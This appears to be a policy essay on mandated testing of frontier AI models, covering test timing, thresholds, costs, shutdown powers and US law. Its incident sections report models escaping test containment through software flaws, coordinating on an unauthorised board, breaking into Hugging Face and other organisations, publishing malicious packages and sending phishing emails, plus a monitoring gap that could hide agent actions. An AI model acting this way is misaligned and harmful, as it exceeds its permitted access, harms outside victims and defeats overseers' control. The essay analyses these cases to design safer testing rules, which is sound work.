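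A model can also gain abilities without new training. ChatGPT Agent solved FrontierMath problems that other systems had failed to solve, probably because it could search the web. SB 53's reporting duty covers "substantially modified" models, and regulators should read that phrase to include new tools, larger token budgets and weaker safeguards.

Open-weight models need the strictest timing for tests because the developer can't recall them after release. California concedes in its own report that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Before publishing the weights, the developer therefore has to make the changes an outsider might make, by removing the safeguards and training the model further on the dangerous task, and then test that version. Developers can fairly object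 that this holds them responsible for what strangers do, but nobody else will have the model while there is still time to withhold it.

### When to test

| Point in a model's life | What a test can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| During training | New abilities and attempts to get out of the training environment | An unfinished model may look weaker than the final one |
| Before use inside the company | Danger to the company's systems and to outsiders its agents can reach | "Use" is hard to define, and delay slows research |
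| Before release | Danger from customers and from people who get around safeguards | Misses harm that has already happened inside |
| After a major update | Abilities added by new training or tools | Someone has to define "major" |
| At fixed intervals | Abilities that users or attackers have discovered since the last test | May fall long after an important change |

Tests at fixed intervals and tests after changes work better together. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a hypothetical American government project monitor its own models with reports roughly every quarter, whenever "effective compute" grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a prepared list. Effective compute is raw computing adjusted for improvements in training methods. This adjustment reduces the ageing problem described above.

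She found that OpenAI's policy at the time called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI's rule would produce six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

In 2026 the debate turned to companies' internal use of their models. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before internal and external deployment. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Dario Amodei called in an essay of 30 November for mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. He also suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a powerful new model to help build its successor.

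According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day waiting period. That is long enough for the AI Security Institute's standard tier of testing but not for its most thorough one. Because the value of a waiting period depends on the testing done during it, a law should specify both.

### Harm before release

Requiring models to pass tests before release could not have prevented two incidents involving OpenAI's models. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The breach began in an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

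Smaller incidents came to light as well. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found developer keys for US Department of Education data, and that agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online without instructions. The agents apparently exposed nothing confidential, but they did things nobody had asked for on someone else's systems.

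Running the same tests earlier would not be enough, because the Hugging Face model was already in a test when the attack began, and the containment around it failed. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

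A law could require this kind of containment check before a developer trains a covered model with access to tools. OpenAI's eleven-day delay suggests that the wait would be bearable, although OpenAI judged its own repairs. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitoring, and as of October they hadn't verified the company's fixes. Someone outside the company should repeat at least part of the check.

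Requiring a full evaluation before any internal use would be excessive, since researchers may try dozens of versions of a model for a few minutes each. The duty to test could begin when a model gets internet access or permission to change the company's code, or when many staff start using it regularly.

Several proposals would not cover the incidents that inspired them. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Developers need to be able to provoke bad behaviour in a sealed test without reporting every instance, but the exemption should end once a model affects anything outside the test.

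SB 53 has a similar gap. According to the National Law Review, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. Deceiving the developer to defeat its controls also counts, but an agent that simply gets onto the internet may not. Governor Newsom's September order asked experts to consider covering a wider range of loss-of-control events (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

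### From publication to shutdown

A bad result can lead to anything from a paragraph in a public report to an order to switch the model off. Publication does a developer little harm beyond embarrassment, and it helps customers and researchers. A confidential report lets officials see details that would help attackers if published. Requiring safeguards allows the model to stay in use while limiting who can reach the dangerous ability.

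An incident report is less useful if it arrives late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Australia now plans to penalise developers that don't "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks. California has proposed a limit of 48 hours, or 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. But under SB 53 the time limit starts when the developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity since it began a broad review of its models' behaviour in July. A short deadline therefore does little unless developers must also monitor their agents and keep the logs.

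Fines need to be large relative to the cost of complying. In the earlier example, delaying a launch cost $300 million. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 0.3% of that. The AI Kill Switch Act's penalty of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order would reach $300 million in 15 days.

The revised FRONTIER Act would add civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. It makes sense to penalize developers for hiding near misses, but penalties for the near misses themselves would discourage developers from looking for them.

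UA.News reports that under California's plan, a developer could ask a court to suspend a shutdown order, officials would have to lift the order once the danger had passed, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards. CalMatters describes the power to order a shutdown as a backstop for cases in which a company refuses to contain its system. Developers would also need working procedures, agreed with their cloud providers, for halting training and disabling agents. Outside specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist these procedures or copy itself elsewhere.

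Bureau of AI, a small risk-management blog, objects that "emergency" in California's plan and "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act's outline are matters of judgement with no stated evidence behind them. Rules for emergency powers can't list every emergency, but they could list a few findings that count as one unless the developer shows otherwise, such as a model copying itself to a server that nobody at the company controls.

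### One worrying result under two rules

Suppose that on 1 March a new model takes over the regulator's simulated network in 9 of 30 attempts, and its developer plans to launch it on 22 March.

Under a reporting rule with a 72-hour deadline, officials have the result by 4 March. They can demand the logs, warn hospitals and power companies, and prepare a court case if they have the power to bring one. The launch goes ahead unless the developer changes its mind or officials act within 18 days. Officials could do a lot in that time, but only if the government has skilled staff.

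Suppose the law instead blocks any model whose true success rate is above 20%. Nine successes in 30 give an estimate of 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 49%, and a model with a true rate of exactly 20% would do at least this well about 13% of the time. The developer would have good grounds to appeal a block, but letting the model through would mean ignoring the regulator's own best estimate.

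A rule can provide for this in advance by setting three outcomes. With 30 attempts and a 20% limit, the regulator could clear a model that succeeds at most twice, block one that succeeds 11 times or more, and order further attempts for anything in between. A model exactly at the limit would have less than a 5% chance of being cleared and less than a 5% chance of being blocked. At the computing costs estimated for the specimen clause, 60 more attempts would cost roughly $10,000 to $26,000. If the model succeeds in 27 of the 90 attempts, the interval narrows to about 21% to 41%, and the regulator can block it with some confidence.

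The developer might then add safeguards and ask for a new test of whether attackers can get past them. Meanwhile, the regulator could let vetted security companies use the model, which would limit the harm from a false alarm.

A missed danger has different consequences. If testers left out a tool and the model succeeded only once, it would pass the gate, and customers might take official clearance as a sign of safety. Under the reporting rule, the same mistake would leave officials uninformed, but at least they would not have approved the model.

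### Where to set the thresholds

Whether to act against a model depends on the chance *p* that it is dangerous, the loss *C* from acting if it is safe, and the harm *H* that acting would prevent if it is dangerous. Acting is worthwhile when the expected harm prevented exceeds the expected loss, *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

| Action | Cost if the model is safe | Harm prevented if it is dangerous | Act when the chance of danger exceeds |
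|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | $1 million | $1 billion | 0.1% |
| Three-month delay | $300 million | $1 billion | 23% |
| Three-month delay | $300 million | $10 billion | 3% |

The figures are invented, but they show why using a single threshold for every consequence is a mistake. Hastings-Woodhouse reaches a similar conclusion without arithmetic. She wants a clear gap between the level of model ability that staff must report and the level at which development must stop, so that leaders hear about a danger before they have to act on it.

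Companies have struggled to define such levels. When Hastings-Woodhouse reviewed their frameworks in September 2025, only xAI's named the benchmarks it would use to track dangerous abilities, and xAI had not decided which scores would trigger a response. Companies were more specific about when they would test again than about what result would make them stop.

Part of the problem is that nobody knows which score on a simulated network corresponds to a real disaster. Legal penalties for breaking promises also encourage companies to make vague ones. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and he takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". A more charitable reading is that a careful lawyer promises the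 state only what the company is certain to do. Either way, thresholds that companies write for themselves tend to become less demanding once they are enforceable, so the regulator should write the ones that carry penalties. It should also set a date for revising them, since a limit chosen before anyone has seen the next generation of models is partly a guess.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is for frontier models. An unclear result would keep a model off the market under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, but Anthropic's draft would allow the model to be released. Few test results could give officials the proof of near-term, large-scale harm that the draft requires.

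The burden of proof could instead depend on what the tests have found. A developer whose model shows little dangerous ability in a sound test could release it unless officials had specific evidence against doing so. Once a model crosses a published threshold, the developer would have to show that its safeguards and containment work. Outsiders can attack and measure both. The developer would not have to prove that the model could never cause a catastrophe, because nobody can currently prove that. Representative Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, asks for roughly this when she says companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

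A law also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. An understaffed agency will let dangerous models launch if silence counts as approval, and can ban a model by doing nothing if silence counts as refusal. The fairest default depends on the test result. A model below the threshold may launch when the deadline passes, while a model above it must wait while its developer asks a court to order a decision.

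## What do required evaluations cost, and what harm can they do?

A leading developer can easily afford the computing and staff for required evaluations, but waiting for the results can cost it far more. A small company might not be able to afford the same evaluations. The tests can also harm outsiders. In 2026, models from four developers got into other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations.

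### Computing

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the computing cost at about $40,000 for running nine models through nine agent benchmarks, which test models on multi-step tasks. That is roughly $4,400 per model. Running everything eight times to measure the models' reliability would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

Hard tests cost more when models fail them. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on 341 advanced mathematics tasks each, at a total cost of $125,606. Failed runs averaged about $57 and successful ones about $28. If tests for dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, a reassuring result, in which the model fails, will usually cost more than an alarming one.

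A regulator can't safely save money by reducing how much computing a model may use in a test, because tests with modest limits appear to understate models' ability on cyber tasks, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Shortening the test has cut the cost of some fixed question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 without changing how models rank, but the best saving for agent tests is about 3.5-fold, according to Hugging Face.

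Realistic tests of behaviour are expensive too. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports spending about $160,000 on one set of results, plus $32,000 on earlier versions that the paper left out. That money paid for developing a method, so applying it to one new model should cost less. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities may cost millions of dollars a year.

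### People and time

Reliable figures for staff and participants are scarce, so the table below combines published computing costs with assumptions about pay and delay.

| Item | Approximate cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nine agent benchmarks, run eight times on one model | $36,000 | Hugging Face's computing figures |
| Six evaluators for four months | $600,000 | Assumes $300,000 per person per year |
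| Participants in a biology trial with 153 people | Up to $600,000 | Assumes $25 an hour for up to 156 hours each |
| Launch delayed by 20 business days | $92 million | Assumes, as before, that three months' delay costs $300 million |

Paying participants in the biology trial could cost nearly $2 million if it enrolled 500 people, about the number needed to detect a doubling of beginners' success rate. The trial would also need laboratory space, supplies and supervisors.

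Official estimates are almost no help in predicting what a frontier mandate would cost. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Commission was considering products such as hiring software, and legislators added the duty to evaluate general-purpose models later.

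Calendar time is the largest item in the table, but also the easiest to reduce. A test that finishes before the developer's other launch preparations doesn't delay the launch. Outside evaluations can last more than 20 business days, and as Charnock and colleagues note, longer ones also occupy the staff who oversee the evaluators. A regulator could start testing on a near-final version of the model and repeat only the most important tests on the final one.

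Delay also harms the people who would have used the model, especially if it would speed up medical research. But most users can keep working with the previous model, so a month's delay deprives them only of a month of the improvement. Delay is therefore a fairly weak objection to a short test of a routine upgrade, and a stronger one to an open-ended review.

### The burden on small developers

Suppose that a full programme of tests, staff and outside evaluators costs $5 million a year.

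| Developer's annual revenue | Share of revenue spent on the programme |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.025% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $20 million | 25% |

A duty that applied to everyone would therefore favour large firms. The EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, seems to have done so too. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites soon cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, and that concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%. Large suppliers could presumably reassure nervous customers more easily than small ones.

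Most frontier AI laws exempt small developers. Under a $500 million revenue threshold, a company with $20 million in revenue would not have to run the evaluations, so the claim that such a mandate would crush start-ups is mostly wrong. A growing firm could still hesitate to pass the threshold, though legislators can reduce that problem by phasing in the requirements over a year or two. A large customer might also ask an exempt supplier for the full set of tests.

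Computing is a minor expense for small developers, because models that are cheap to run are also cheap to test. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that running Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, cost $197 on GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1. Staff are a fixed cost, about the same whichever model they test. A regulator that ran the common tests itself, free of charge, would spare small developers most of that cost.

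High costs can also entrench large firms. If only developers can afford repeated agent tests, universities and journalists can't check the developers' results. Hugging Face makes this argument and proposes that evaluators share detailed logs so that others don't have to pay for the same runs again. Public money for outside testing would help, whatever the law requires of developers.

### When a test harms outsiders

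In the test that led to the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tried to cut its models off from the internet. The models got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a software service that OpenAI let them use. They exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to pass the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several conditions that made this more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also hadn't applied its usual safeguards or its monitoring of agents' reasoning to this evaluation. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. One internal team had noticed the messages and some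 forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant these signs were.

The attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had broken into three real organisations. The runs took place in or with test environments built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' security risks. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

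The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation after all and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic rightly says that three uncontrolled cases can't show that newer models behave better. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

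Irregular's tests also led to incidents involving other developers' models. A Meta model got online through a misconfiguration and exploited a flaw in an outside service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. OpenAI disclosed a similar case. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' protected systems during a test in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said that Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real and did no damage. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

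Even the British government's AI Security Institute had an accident during an evaluation. Mythos 5 invented online personas, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to the project's developers, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

One evaluator's mistakes affected four developers. A mandate that sends every developer to a few licensed evaluators would increase this risk, so officials should check the evaluators' systems as well as their independence.

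### Rules for safe testing

Models got out in three ways, and each calls for a different precaution.

| How the model reached outsiders | Cases | Most useful rule |
|---|---|---|
| It exploited unknown flaws in the test environment | OpenAI's test that led to Hugging Face | Several layers of isolation, with live monitoring |
| Testers left an internet connection open by mistake | Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI tests involving Irregular | Somebody other than the builder checks the connection before testing starts |
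| Testers gave the model internet access on purpose | AI Security Institute | A list of permitted destinations, with human approval for anything else |

American agencies have already written most of the necessary technical advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, tells testers to expect that agents will often find misconfigurations, to give agents as little access as possible, and to route any connection through a monitored gateway. These practices are voluntary. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The Irregular cases show why prompts aren't enough, since the prompt itself was wrong.

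Some fixes take very little effort. The company Irregular invented shared its name with a real internet domain. Testers could instead use addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that no real business can own them.

Isolating a test from the internet makes it less realistic. The AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have, and removing that access could hide some of their ability. A saved copy of useful websites would preserve part of the realism. Where that isn't enough, I think the regulator should accept a less informative test rather than risk an attack on strangers.

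A mandate must also make clear who authorises each test. A named manager should approve a written list of the systems the model may attack, and the instructions to the model should match that list. An official order to test a model can't authorise anyone to enter a third party's computers, because only the owner of those computers can consent. America's main computer crime law generally punishes intentional access. It may not cover a tester who honestly believed the network was closed, so victims need a civil remedy.

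Monitoring should happen during the test, with somebody on duty who can stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A regulator could adopt that limit, at least until automatic shutdown becomes reliable. Before a restart, testers should check that the monitors, network limits and shutdown controls work. American agencies recommend this check, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

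Liability is still unclear. The Record asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victims were considering legal action, and none answered. A statute could require the developer to compensate victims first, then let the developer recover the money from an evaluator at fault, so that victims wouldn't have to work out who had misconfigured what. If a government runs the test, it should compensate the victims. Small evaluators would need insurance or a cap on liability, since a single large claim could close a non-profit.

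Victims of an incident also need to hear about it promptly. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and a mandate could set the same deadline for telling the victim. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that an evaluator may discover a fault months later, and asks whether the evaluator could then identify which clients' tests the fault affected. Keeping a record of each test's configuration would let the evaluator do so.

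Investigators should choose which period to examine. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the outside analysis of the Hugging Face attack to 7–13 July, although its staff had seen warning signs in May.

Finally, the law needs to account for tests that are unsafe to run. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident and was not ready to resume most testing until around 1 October. A law that required those tests before release would have delayed every model waiting for one. The regulator should be able to postpone a test, and to block a model's release during the pause if earlier results give specific grounds for concern.

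### Dangerous findings and stolen models

A report that a model can help make a pathogen may be useful to both officials and terrorists. The danger depends on how much detail the report includes. A score reveals little, but the prompts that produced it, or an expert's corrections of the model's mistakes, could serve as instructions for making the pathogen. Similarly, a report on safeguards can include how many hours an expert needed to break them without describing the method.

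Deciding what to remove is hard even for specialists. In December 2011, an American advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of experiments that had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets. The board supported publishing revised versions in March 2012. Some scientists needed the details to watch for dangerous mutations, but others feared that somebody would copy the work.

The public could see which danger a required evaluation tested, the general method, the result and its uncertainty. The regulator would receive the full record, but its staff should keep the most hazardous material on separate computers and not collect details they don't need, because a central archive of every developer's worst findings would be a tempting target for spies.

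Testing can also create something dangerous, such as a version of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests. The law should require testers to guard that version at least as closely as the original and to delete it once nobody needs it for repeat tests.

Most evaluations don't require the developer to hand over the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let outsiders examine parts of a model's internal workings while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Cryptographic methods could eventually protect more information, but they are still too slow and awkward for reliable use on large models. No interface can stop evaluators from unintentionally carrying know-how between developers, so contracts have to address that risk.

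### Speech, secrets and searches in American law

Companies have used the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to challenge laws that make them publish information. The Supreme Court set a fairly lenient standard in *Zauderer* (1985), when it let Ohio require a lawyer to disclose in his advertisements that clients who lost might owe litigation costs. A state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" of this kind if the requirement is reasonably related to its purpose and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the court refused to apply that standard to a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about state services, including abortion.

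Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California involved requirements closer to AI evaluations. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. The court thought the second law probably violated the First Amendment even though the assessments would be confidential.

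A developer could argue that catastrophic risk is just as controversial, so the state can't make developers write an opinion about it. The best reply is that a network attack test measures what a product does. "The model completed 32 steps" is a fact, and California isn't asking what the developer thinks of anyone's speech. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court also said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

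Requiring developers to report the result of a specified test is probably easier to defend in court than requiring them to explain whether a risk is acceptable. Required tests for manipulation or false statements are more open to legal challenge, because officials may have to judge the content of what a model writes.

A release gate also raises the objection that the government is censoring speech before publication. In *Bernstein* (1999), an appeals panel accepted this objection and struck down licensing rules for exporting encryption source code. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the full court never decided the question. Developers who publish model weights could make the same argument. Officials could answer that people read source code to learn how a program works but use weights almost entirely to run a model. Courts haven't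 settled that question, so a gate for open-weight models is legally riskier than a testing duty.

Trade secrets have separate protection under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data that pesticide makers had to submit, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that disclosing data the government had promised to keep secret could be a taking. But Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after a 1978 law made the disclosure terms clear, because it had chosen to apply for pesticide registration on those terms.

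An AI law should therefore state in advance which results officials may publish. A court could still strike it down, as another appeals court did in 2002 with a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. Publishing a model's test score would be much easier to defend than publishing its architecture or training methods. Under *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), federal agencies can also withhold confidential business information from public records requests, at least when the company normally keeps it private and the agency has promised to do the same.

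The law also limits inspections. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police demand hotels' guest registers without first giving the hotels a chance to have a neutral official review the demand. A mandate that lets inspectors demand logs or access to models should include a similar quick review, with an exception for emergencies. Congress should also explicitly grant the power to order tests, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute after *Loper Bright* (2024).

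### Testing once for several countries

If five countries each spent 20 business days testing the same model, one after another, the launch would slip by 100 business days, which would cost $460 million under the earlier assumption about delay. If they all tested during the same four weeks, the delay would cost $92 million. Countries could therefore avoid most of the cost of duplication by agreeing on a timetable, even if they never accepted one another's results.

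Mutual recognition would save more staff time. OECD members, mostly rich countries, agreed in 1981 to accept one another's chemical safety data when laboratories follow shared test guidelines and good laboratory practice. The OECD estimated in 2019 that this saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year. Each government still decides whether a chemical is safe enough.

That division would also suit AI. A country could accept another's logs and scores but make its own release decision, because that decision depends on how much risk its public will tolerate. The countries would need common instructions, a common log format, and inspections of one another's evaluators.

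Relying entirely on one test would be unwise, though, because a mistake like Irregular's would spread to every country that accepted the result, and developers could prepare for a single version. Governments also won't share tests built on classified information with rivals, so an arrangement between Britain, the EU and the United States is much more plausible than one that includes China. Partners could share a set of results while each ran a short secret test of its own in the same four weeks.
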